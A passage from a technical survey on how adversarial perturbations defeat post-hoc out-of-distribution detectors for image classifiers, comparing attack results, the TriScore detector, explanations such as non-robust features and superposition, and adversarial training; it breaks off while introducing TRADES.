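Classifier attacks and score-lowering attacks start from the same ID images, but the detector should reject the perturbed images in a test of the first and accept them in a test of the second. If a perturbation changes the predicted class from cat to dog and also pushes the detection score below the threshold, the rejection counts as a success in the first test and a failure in the second. A high AUROC under a classifier attack therefore means that the score drops sharply when an ID image is slightly altered. An attacker who wants the detector to reject good images can exploit that sensitivity.

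Lorenz and colleagues' definitions contain the same tension. They adopt the principle that a perturbation which preserves an image's meaning does not change whether it is ID or OOD, and they describe attacked images as altered ID data. By that principle the attacked cat is still ID, yet they count rejecting it as correct. Rejecting it makes sense if the goal is to catch wrong labels, but then "OOD" means that the classifier is probably wrong rather than that the image shows none of the known classes.

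### Sixteen detectors against four classifier attacks

Lorenz and colleagues presented their study at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. They used four attacks:

- PGD takes many small steps that increase the classifier's loss on the correct label.
- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step in the same direction.
- DeepFool treats the boundary between classes as flat and looks for the smallest change that crosses it.
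- Masked PGD alters only a small square of the image, with no limit on the size of the change, so the result is visible.

PGD and FGSM used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC for some of the detectors, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, DeepFool |
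|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 84.5% | 79.2% | 79.6% | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 80.7% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 73.3% | 65.1% |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 69.2% | 82.1% | 85.8% | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| ViM | 56.8% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 5.2% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| MSP | 43.6% | 81.1% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% |
| Energy | 39.6% | 81.0% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% |
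| "GRAM" | 22.5% | 56.5% | 60.9% | 0.1% | 59.7% | 55.0% |

The last row probably refers to the Gram-matrix detector, but Lorenz and colleagues cite a paper on a different method, gradient norms.

Lorenz and colleagues' results for two other networks are unreliable. The columns for a 200-class version of ImageNet and for Swin-T, a vision transformer, match in every row, although the networks and classes differ. Within those columns, the FGSM and DeepFool results are also identical. They also list Swin-T's accuracy as 96%, whereas Gursoy and Mansard found that it classified 81% of 2,000 ImageNet images correctly.

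PGD and DeepFool both changed the predicted class of nearly every CIFAR-10 image, but MSP detects DeepFool's images almost as well as it detects natural outliers and does worse than chance on PGD's. An attack's success against the classifier is therefore a poor guide to how easy its images are to detect.

Mahalanobis distance shows the opposite pattern on ImageNet. It separates PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly but does no better than chance against DeepFool. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC is 84% under PGD, 51% under FGSM and 53% under DeepFool. Its robustness therefore depends on which classifier attack is used. Lorenz and colleagues advise against testing with FGSM because it is weaker than PGD. This is good advice for logit scores, but with Mahalanobis distance, attacks that are weaker against the classifier are often harder to detect.

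### Why a long attack makes the wrong answer look certain

PGD increases the classification loss for the correct class y. With logits z_k, softmax probabilities F_k and energy score E, the loss and its gradient are

$$
J = -\log F_y = E - z_y, \qquad \nabla J = \sum_{k \ne y} F_k\,(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y)
$$

Each step lowers the correct logit relative to the others and favours the wrong classes that already have the highest probability. If only the correct class y and one wrong class m have noticeable probability, the gradient of J is F_m(∇z_m − ∇z_y).

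While y is the predicted class, MSP equals F_y, so increasing J lowers it. Once m becomes the predicted class, MSP equals F_m, and the gradient of its logarithm is F_y(∇z_m − ∇z_y), which has the same sign as the gradient of J at every pixel. From then on, a PGD attack on the classifier and an attack that raises MSP take the same steps.

J has no upper limit, so PGD keeps going after the label has changed. Take a photograph of a cat with logits of 10 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for eight other classes, and let the attack lower the cat logit and raise the dog logit by equal amounts:

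| | Cat logit | Dog logit | MSP | Energy score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 3 | 0.999 | 10.0 | 0.001 |
| At the boundary | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| After more steps | 0 | 13 | 0.99998 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

DeepFool stops near the middle row, where both scores are low. A long PGD attack ends near the last row, where the network assigns a higher probability to "dog" than it originally assigned to "cat". MSP exceeds its original value once the lead of "dog" is larger than the original 7-point lead of "cat".

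This probably explains part of the difference between datasets. On CIFAR-10, PGD usually has to overturn a large lead, and MSP's AUROC after the attack is 44%. The ResNet-50 network classifies only 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly, so its original leads are presumably smaller, and the AUROC is 4%. DeepFool's images are also harder to detect on ImageNet, where uncertain predictions are more common.

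An attack that goes too far has the opposite effect on Mahalanobis distance. Nothing in J keeps the features near the average for dogs, so a long attack can push them well past it, or away from it in directions where dog photographs hardly vary. This raises the energy score but also increases the distance. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the robustness of Mahalanobis distance to its use of the covariance. That may explain why PGD changes the distance so much, but the covariance gives no protection against DeepFool on ImageNet. The size of the change in the features is an explanation that fits the results better, since DeepFool keeps that change small.

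A detector attack removes this advantage because it follows the gradient of the distance itself and can stop when the distance reaches a normal value. For logit scores, it also does more damage than a classifier attack. Stoica and colleagues also used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, and their score-raising attack reduced MSP's AUROC to 3.8%, compared with 43.6% under the classifier attack. A classifier attack has to use part of its budget to undo a confident correct prediction, whereas a score-raising attack starts from an outlier, usually with a less certain prediction, and can strengthen whichever class the network already ranks highest.

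### TriScore

Gursoy and Mansard designed *TriScore* in the hope that a classifier attack would not hide all three of its signals at once. Each signal is higher for more suspicious images:

- The energy signal is the negative energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit on ID images.
- The boundary signal estimates how little the features would have to move before the top logit fell level with the average of the next four. The estimate divides the gap between them by the length of the gap's gradient.
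- The consistency signal measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped.

A long PGD attack makes the energy signal and the size of the logit gap look normal, but the wrong prediction may still be less stable than a correct one when the image changes slightly. Gursoy and Mansard convert each signal to a value a_j, the number of standard deviations above its ID average. They then give more weight to signals that exceed a cutoff κ_j, set at the 90th percentile of ID images for energy and the 70th for the other two. With higher scores meaning more in-distribution, the result is

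$$
S = -\sum_j w_j a_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_j/0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/0.6}}, \qquad r_j = \max(0,\; a_j - \kappa_j)
$$

If two signals are at 0 and the third is at 3 with a cutoff of 0.5, the third gets 97% of the weight and S is −2.9. A plain average would give −1, diluting the only signal that responded. The weighting raised average AUROC under attack across four networks from 61.9% to 65.8%.

The test used ten classifier attacks, including the four from the study by Lorenz and colleagues. Attacks that limit the change to each pixel used a limit of 4/255. The table gives AUROC averaged over the ten attacks, along with the best of 15 other detectors. PRO is a detector that perturbs each input before scoring it. FPR95 here is the share of clean ID images that TriScore flags when it catches 95% of attacked images.

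| Backbone | TriScore | Best other detector | Energy | TriScore's FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 60.4% (PRO) | 54.6% | 88.6% |
| RegNet | 72.0% | 71.1% (PRO) | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.1% | 62.0% (GEN) | 59.6% | 84.1% |
| Swin-T | 65.9% | 65.4% (GEN) | 59.4% | 80.0% |

TriScore has the highest average on every network, but it leads by less than two points and still performs poorly. To catch 95% of attacked images, an operator would have to flag between 71% and 89% of ordinary ones.

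TriScore is also not always better than its parts. On ResNet-50, the consistency signal alone averages at least 63%, slightly more than the full score, though it does worse on the other three networks. Much of the benefit may come from combining detectors in general. Gursoy and Mansard found that merging the image rankings from GEN, k-nearest-neighbour and MSP gave 66.8% on average, one point more than TriScore. Unlike TriScore, that method needs a large store of training features.

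The ten attacks also overlap. AutoAttack is a suite that includes APGD-CE, which is itself one of the ten. The two give AUROCs within 0.3 points of each other for every detector, so the average counts nearly the same attack twice.

These figures differ sharply from those of Lorenz and colleagues under PGD, but not under FGSM. Both groups attacked ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. Under FGSM, the energy score's AUROC was 73% in one study and 74% in the other. Under PGD, it was 49% for Gursoy and Mansard and 0.1% for Lorenz and colleagues. The budget cannot explain the gap, and the number of steps probably does not either, since the AUROC was still 44% under a 100-step version of PGD in the *TriScore* tests. One group's attack seems to have pushed images much further past the boundary, but the published settings do not explain why.

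### An attacker who targets both

Gursoy and Mansard also tested an attacker who knows the detector. This attacker wants the classifier to choose a wrong class and the detector to accept the image. Each step moves the pixels in the direction

$$
\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\nabla J}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert} + w\,\frac{\nabla S}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert}\right)
$$

Dividing each gradient by its length puts the two on the same scale, so w directly controls how much weight the attacker gives the detector. The boundary signal itself contains a gradient, so differentiating it exactly would require second derivatives. To avoid these, the attack treats the length of that inner gradient as a constant within each step and recomputes it at the next.

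The attack took 40 steps with a budget of 4/255 on 2,000 images per network. The threshold accepted 95% of clean ID images. The table gives the share of attacked images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted:

| Backbone | w = 0 (classifier only) | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
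| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

A small weight on the detector is enough to defeat TriScore on all four networks. The attack made only one attempt per image, so even the 86.5% on ViT-B/16 is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Larger weights work less well because the attack stops changing the label. At w = 4, the success rates are close to the shares of images that the classifiers got wrong before any attack (24%, 15%, 20% and 19%), so nearly all of the apparent successes are probably images that were already misclassified.

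The column for w = 0 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A pure classifier attack should change almost every label, so a success rate of 16% on Swin-T would mean that TriScore flagged about 84% of the attacked images. That would guarantee an AUROC of at least about 80%, but the reported AUROC under PGD is 63%. Gursoy and Mansard also report elsewhere that TriScore flags only 7% of images from the ten attacks on Swin-T at the same 5% false-alarm rate. The jump in success rate between w = 0 and w = 0.25 may therefore be exaggerated, although the high success rates at the better weights do not depend on the w = 0 result.

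At least 99% of the perturbed images also evaded detectors that the attacker had not targeted: energy, MSP, the maximum logit, GEN and a gradient-based score. A long classifier attack tends to raise logit scores anyway, which makes this result less surprising. The list includes no feature-distance score, so it does not show whether the same images would fool a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who targets it, and they limit their claim to attacks on the classifier.

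Lorenz and colleagues also distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector. They propose four levels of testing. The first uses strong attacks on the classifier, and the second extends the tests to larger datasets and varied networks. The third covers how a defence would counter an attack, including one that approximates gradients the defence tries to hide. Only the fourth includes attacks tailored to the detector and attacks that make outliers look ID. Their experiments address the first two levels.

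### Checking a robustness figure

The results depend on which images the attacker perturbed and which verdict the researchers counted as correct. For classifier attacks, they also depend on whether the test includes images whose predicted label did not change. FGSM succeeded on only 59% of CIFAR-10 images in the study by Lorenz and colleagues. If the other 41% stay in the test, accepting a perturbed cat image that is still classified correctly counts as a detector error.

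An attack's result can also depend on the function it optimized. PGD is a search procedure that can increase the classification loss, the detection score or a substitute for the score. A result for one objective may not hold for the others, and a mismatched objective can make a detector look more robust than it is.

A classifier attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves an uncertain prediction, while one that uses all its steps can leave a very confident one. A detector evaluation needs to include both short and long classifier attacks, because Mahalanobis distance can catch the long ones and miss the short ones. For attacks on the detection score, more steps and several random starts make the test more demanding.

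Perturbation budgets are comparable only when the images are similar and the change is measured the same way. A typical ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels and 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. A budget of 4/255 on ImageNet is therefore not necessarily a milder attack than 8/255 on CIFAR. DeepFool minimizes the overall size of the change without limiting the change to any individual pixel value.

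FPR95 has two definitions, which can give very different impressions of the same detector. On RegNet, TriScore flags 71% of clean images when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacked ones. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of clean images, it misses about 90% of attacked ones. Gursoy and Mansard report the first figure as FPR95, while papers that treat ID as the positive class would report the second. Lorenz and colleagues describe FPR95 as the share of images wrongly accepted as ID, but they built their tests on OpenOOD, whose evaluation code uses Gursoy and Mansard's definition. Their AUROC figures avoid this ambiguity.

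## Why the scores inherit the classifier's brittleness

A post-hoc detector applies a formula to a network trained for another purpose. Some formulas pick the largest probability and others compare thousands of channel statistics. Small perturbations defeat both kinds, partly because a perturbation that changes the network's features also changes what the detector computes from them. Researchers still disagree about why such small perturbations change the features so much.

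### Scores as functions of features

The detection score has the form S(x) = s(h(x)), where h(x) is the feature vector and s is the detector's formula. Logit scores fit this form because the last layer computes the logits from h. For detectors that use earlier layers, h stands for the activations of those layers.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive how much a small perturbation can increase a classifier's loss. The same reasoning applies to any differentiable score. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, then to first order

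$$
|S(x+\delta) - S(x)| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|
$$

A full-size step along the gradient's signs reaches this limit. The bound also holds for larger perturbations if we use the sum's largest value within the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how much the first-order term explains by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with several defences at various strengths. For attacks of about 1/255, the average gradient size almost completely determined how vulnerable a classifier was, whichever defence it was trained with.

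The chain rule splits the gradient of a detection score into two factors:

$$
\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}
$$

The first factor depends on the detector's formula, and the second describes how strongly the backbone's features respond to each pixel. Someone who adds a detector to a frozen network can change only the first. Multiplying the score by 0.01 makes its gradient a hundred times smaller, but it shrinks the gap between the scores of ID images and outliers equally. A more robust formula has to give less weight to the directions in which a perturbation easily moves the features.

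That is a problem if the same directions separate ID images from outliers. Suppose feature A is on average 4 higher for ID images than for outliers, and feature B is 1 higher. Both are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can raise A by 5 and B by 0.5 at the same time within the budget.

| Score | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|
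| A | 99.8% | 24% |
| A + B | 99.4% | 40% |
| B | 76% | 64% |

Of the three detectors, the one without A is the most robust but the worst on ordinary images. A better formula cannot avoid this trade-off when the most informative features are also the most sensitive.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

There is a well-known argument that informative features often are the sensitive ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

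$$
\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0
$$

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make its average agreement with the label, measured by y·f(x), negative. If the average is 0.4 and the attacker can lower y·f(x) by 0.6 on every input, the average becomes −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a classifier will use such features whenever they help, even if people cannot see them.

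To test whether these patterns predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images that looked mislabelled. They perturbed each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to some target class, then used that class as its label. For example, a photograph of a dog might be invisibly perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test photographs well.

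Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 62% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, the target was always the next class in the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer, but accuracy was still 33%.

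These experiments concern class labels, so applying them to detection requires assuming that the same patterns also make images score as more ID. This is a small step for logit scores. A pattern that helps the network recognise cats raises the "cat" logit, and a large logit counts as evidence that the image is ID, so adding the pattern to a picture of a house number should raise its score. The inference is weaker for feature-distance scores, because the rest of the feature vector also has to resemble the training data.

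If y = +1 means ID and y = −1 means OOD, any score that works on clean images and reverses under attack is by definition a useful non-robust feature, so calling it one doesn't explain the failure. A proper test would perturb ID images and outliers until the detector swapped their labels, train a new detector on the perturbed images with the swapped labels, and check whether it worked on clean images.

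Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, ran a similar test with classifiers that separate drones from everything else. They trained a small classification head on each of three frozen ImageNet backbones, perturbed images towards random labels, and trained new models on the perturbed images. At budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 of the pixel range, the new models for two of the backbones recognised the planted patterns almost perfectly in other perturbed images, while those for the third did no better than chance. On the original images, all the models trained at a budget of 0.5 performed at chance.

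This result is a reason for caution about applying the argument to detection, but it is weak evidence about invisible changes because its budget of 0.25 is 64/255, eight times the usual limit. At 4/255, the new models for all three backbones beat chance on perturbed images. The classification head was also trained on non-drone examples, whereas a post-hoc detector is normally built without outlier examples.

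Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are generally useful. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of the findings, these features are specific to one task and transfer poorly to others. A backbone learns its features for classification, so brittle patterns that help tell cats from dogs may be poor at telling either from an outlier. They could still influence the score because the detector cannot filter them out.

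### Blind spots and overlapping concepts

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may also have other causes. A perturbation could exploit an accidental flaw in one network without adding any pattern that predicts a class. Crawford and colleagues separate the two cases by checking whether the perturbation also affects other networks. They attack one network, then run the original and perturbed images through four others that differ only in their random starting weights.

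The measure is the change in the average output of the four networks, divided by the typical difference in that output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a weakness specific to the attacked network. A value of 1 means that the other networks' output changes as much as it does between real images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) is a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights.

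| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not listed |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not listed |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not listed | not listed | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not listed | not listed | 3.5% |

With ordinary training, most successful attacks at 1/255 exploit blind spots, while nearly all those at 8/255 change patterns that the other networks also use. SAM removes many blind spots, but changing the shared patterns takes an average perturbation of about 3.3/255 with or without it. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on perturbed images, raises that average to 13/255.

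If detection scores behave similarly, attacks at 1/255, such as Fort's, may exploit partly different weaknesses from attacks at 8/255. Attacks on different weaknesses also respond differently to harmless image changes. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images attacked at 16/255. Ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, but images optimized not to fool the other networks kept it only 4% of the time and returned to their original label 86% of the time. A detector that compares predictions on mirrored and cropped copies, as TriScore does, should therefore catch blind-spot attacks more reliably than attacks on shared patterns.

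Another explanation is superposition: networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Suppose a layer stores three concepts in two dimensions, 120° apart. Raising one concept by 1 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. In larger layers each overlap can be much smaller, but an attacker can combine many of them. If 100 unrelated concepts each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target concept, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 1.

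Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in synthetic settings where they could control the amount of superposition. The perturbations that PGD found matched those they had calculated from the overlaps between features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one, but notes that no explanation is widely accepted. Both works are about classifiers. For a detector, superposition would mean that many small changes to unrelated concepts could give an outlier the feature readings of an ID image.

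### No training signal around outliers

Ordinary training rewards the correct label on each training image. It sets no target for images that belong to none of the classes, and it doesn't directly control the classifier's output on images close to a training image. The score's behavior on both kinds of image is a by-product of fitting the training data.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the loss gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap grew during training. They suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradients they had before training. The experiment used only in-distribution test images. The effect could be stronger on outliers, which differ more from the training data.

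Stoica and colleagues base their defence on the idea that scores fluctuate more around outliers than around ID images. They make 25 noisy copies of an image by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and compute the detection score of each copy. They measure instability by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their median. For the scores 5, 6, 6, 7 and 10, the median is 6, the distances are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4, and the median absolute deviation is 1.

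If scores fluctuate more around outliers, ranking images by the stability of their scores should separate outliers from in-distribution images. The table shows how well this works for GEN, averaged over the outlier datasets. The last column gives the results of ranking the same images by the median of their 25 scores.

| ID dataset | AUROC, stability alone | AUROC, median score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.45% | 83.73% |
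| CIFAR-100 | 34.35% | 69.85% |
| ImageNet | 38.44% | 84.18% |

On CIFAR-10, stability helps somewhat to distinguish ID images from outliers, with an AUROC between 61% for textures and 78% for house numbers. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, outliers usually have more stable scores than ID images instead. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and handwritten digits as outliers, the AUROC is only 18%. The result also depends on the score. For the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, stability alone reaches an AUROC of 82%.

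Stoica and colleagues suggest that a network may respond little to some far-OOD images and give them consistently low scores. The strength of the noise may also matter. A standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the largest budget in their attacks. Noise that strong can lower a high ID score considerably, while an outlier's score has less room to fall if it is already low.

The test therefore measures fluctuations over a wide neighbourhood, not how steep the score is at the image itself. For weak noise with standard deviation σ, and with g_i for the gradient entries, the typical random change and the largest adversarial change are approximately

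$$
\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|
$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that these two measures of the gradient were almost proportional across their CIFAR-10 networks. If that also holds across images, much weaker noise would better indicate which images are easy to attack.

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PRO, applied a single small perturbation step instead of random noise. On CIFAR-10, the softmax scores of outliers generally shifted more than those of ID images. On ImageNet, many ID scores hardly moved, but a notable share fell sharply. So in this test too, the CIFAR-10 pattern does not hold for outliers in general.

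Because the training signal is missing, nothing prevents an input close to an outlier from having a high score. This does not imply that the score is steeper near outliers than near ID images, and an attacker doesn't need it to be. Attacks that lower the scores of ID images also work.

### How many pixels the attacker controls

Small changes add up over all the pixels, so the number of pixels should matter. For a single neuron connected to d pixel values, engineers usually set the starting weights to a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the output about the same size for any number of inputs. The sum of the absolute weights then grows like d × 1/√d = √d. With normally distributed weights, a budget of 1/255 can move the output by about 0.17 for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 inputs, and by about 2.1 for a colour image of 384 by 384 pixels, which has 442,368.

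Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same √d growth for the logits of a broad class of untrained networks, almost regardless of architecture. The result therefore applies directly to the maximum-logit detection score. The proof does not cover residual networks or transformers, which many of the detection experiments use.

To test whether the growth persists after training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels and trained a separate network for each size. The sum of the absolute gradients still grew like √d, and the networks became more vulnerable, though their accuracy on clean images did not change. Enlarging the images added no information, so the extra vulnerability came from the networks, not the images.

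Fort tested how resolution affects a detection score. The backbone, ViT-L/16, takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, but the CIFAR originals are 32 by 32. The attacker perturbs either the original, which the system then enlarges, or the enlarged image itself. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Both attacks use a budget of 1/255.

| Score | No attack | Attacker controls 32×32 | Attacker controls 384×384 |
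|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 93.11% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 90.13% | 71.84% |

The low-resolution results come from only 32 perturbed images, so a standard error of about 5 points is plausible. That is far too small to explain the 52-point difference for the Mahalanobis score.

Both versions use the same network, so the test measures the effect of the attacker's freedom rather than the network's input size. An attacker working directly at 384 by 384 pixels can apply any perturbation that comes from enlarging one made on the small image, and most perturbations at the higher resolution have no low-resolution equivalent. With a perfect search, the attacker would therefore do at least as well with more pixels.

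If enlarging an image copied each pixel into a 12 by 12 block, a low-resolution attacker would have to change all 144 pixels in a block by the same amount. When the 144 gradient entries have the same sign, this attacker needs no more budget than one who can change each pixel separately. When the signs are random, most of the entries cancel, and their sum is typically about 12 times the size of one entry instead of 144 times. The low-resolution attacker would then need roughly 12 times the budget for the same effect. Fort's method of enlarging blends neighbouring pixels, so the exact factor would differ.

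Low resolution does not always protect a detector, however. When Chen and colleagues perturbed both ID images and outliers by 1/255, the Mahalanobis detector did worse than chance on CIFAR-10, although its network takes 32-by-32 images directly. Fort's backbone may resist coarse changes better because of its size or pretraining, or the short attack may not have found the most effective changes.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, studied classifiers at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They made the images by shrinking large photographs, so higher resolutions contained real extra detail. Attacks generally needed smaller changes as the resolution rose, even against adversarially trained networks. For one of these networks, a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of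 vegetable seeds, the typical pixel change that sufficed for 90% of the images fell 2.4-fold, from about 4/255 to 1.7/255. Under the √d rule, it would have fallen sixfold. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet, the fall was 5.5-fold.

Some theorists argue that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes adversarial examples unavoidable. If a class is spread smoothly over such a space, almost all of its images lie close to the edge of any region a classifier assigns to it. A tiny change can then push these images across the edge, however good the classifier is.

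Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes do not fit this assumption. Each class occupies a tiny part of the space, and its share shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. When they put their measurements into one of the theory's formulas, the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, so it guarantees nothing. They leave open how much of the effect of resolution comes from the data and how much from the network design.

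### Where the explanations differ

These explanations can all be partly true. They lead to different predictions about transfer and adversarial training, as the table shows, but several of the entries for detection are inferred from work on classifiers.

| Explanation | Transfer to other backbones | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores share the backbone's features | No prediction | Helps if the features become less sensitive |
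| Non-robust features | Yes, if the training data are similar | Helps by discouraging these features |
| Blind spots of one network | Little | Helps at small budgets |
| Superposition | Yes, if the training data are similar | No clear prediction |
| No training signal around outliers | Only if networks extrapolate alike | Helps less around outliers than around ID images |
| Many input pixels | No prediction | Helps by reducing the gradients |

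Perturbations transfer most easily between scores on the same backbone. If a perturbation makes an OOD image's features match those of an ID image, it fools every score that depends only on the feature vector. A perturbation optimized against a single score may not fool the others, because they may respond to different feature directions. Gursoy and Mansard found that perturbations transferred from TriScore to other scores, but they did not include a feature-distance score, so their result does not settle whether single-score perturbations fool other scores in general.

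Transfer between backbones is a better test of why the features are brittle. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested detection attacks designed for their own network on ATD, another robustly trained detector, and vice versa. The transferred attacks worked moderately well, but much less well than attacks designed for the target. This suggests that the two networks share only some of their weaknesses.

Crawford and colleagues' measurements suggest that attacks should transfer better between ordinary networks than between adversarially trained ones. At 8/255, 37% of successful attacks on their adversarially trained classifier had little effect on its sister networks, compared with 0.2% for ordinary training. Inkawhich and colleagues' CLIP results fit this expectation, since their perturbed pet photographs fooled other models almost as often as the target. However, many of these models have similar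 training data, so the result cannot distinguish between non-robust features and superposition as explanations.

The largest comparison comes from a related task, detecting AI-manipulated images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 detectors, with 3,540 source-target pairs for each attack. Attacks transferred more often when the two detectors shared a backbone or training data. Having exactly the same backbone had the largest effect under one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data did under another. A detector that mostly resisted attacks from one source network could still be vulnerable to attacks from others. If the same holds for OOD detectors, keeping the backbone secret offers little assurance, especially when an attacker can try several public models.

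For adversarial training, the mathematics gives a more specific prediction. Let J again be the classification loss for the correct class y. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training on equal parts clean and perturbed images is, to first order, the same as adding a penalty on the loss gradient:

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(x) + J(x+\delta)\big) \;\approx\; J(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\right|
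$$

Raising all the logits by the same amount does not change J, so the penalty does not discourage it. This shift also leaves the softmax baseline unchanged, but it raises the energy score and the maximum logit. Adversarial training should therefore protect the softmax baseline more directly than the other two scores.

Standard adversarial training provides even that protection only around ID images, because an outlier has no correct class y with which to compute this penalty. A score-raising attack starts from an outlier, so the training helps against it only if the gradients also stay smaller outside the training distribution.

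## Whether adversarially trained classifiers make the scores robust

Adversarial training makes the scores harder to attack, but not by enough. Some improvement is expected if the scores fail because perturbations easily move the backbone's features, since adversarial training makes those features steadier. On an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a score-raising attack at 8/255 reduces GEN's AUROC to 3.5%. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured 61% at the same budget, which is better than chance but too low to rely on. Even without an attack, the adversarially trained network reached only 72%.

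### How the training works

Adversarial training simulates an attacker while the classifier is learning. In its standard form, the network's weights θ solve

$$
\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} -\log F_y(x+\delta)\Big]
$$

where F_y is the softmax probability of the correct class y. For each batch of training images, an inner loop runs PGD to find perturbations that raise the classification loss. The outer step then keeps those perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The attack starts again for the next batch, because perturbations that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. With ten PGD steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

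TRADES, a widely used variant, has separate terms for accuracy and robustness:

$$
\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log F_y(x) + \beta \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\delta)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}
$$

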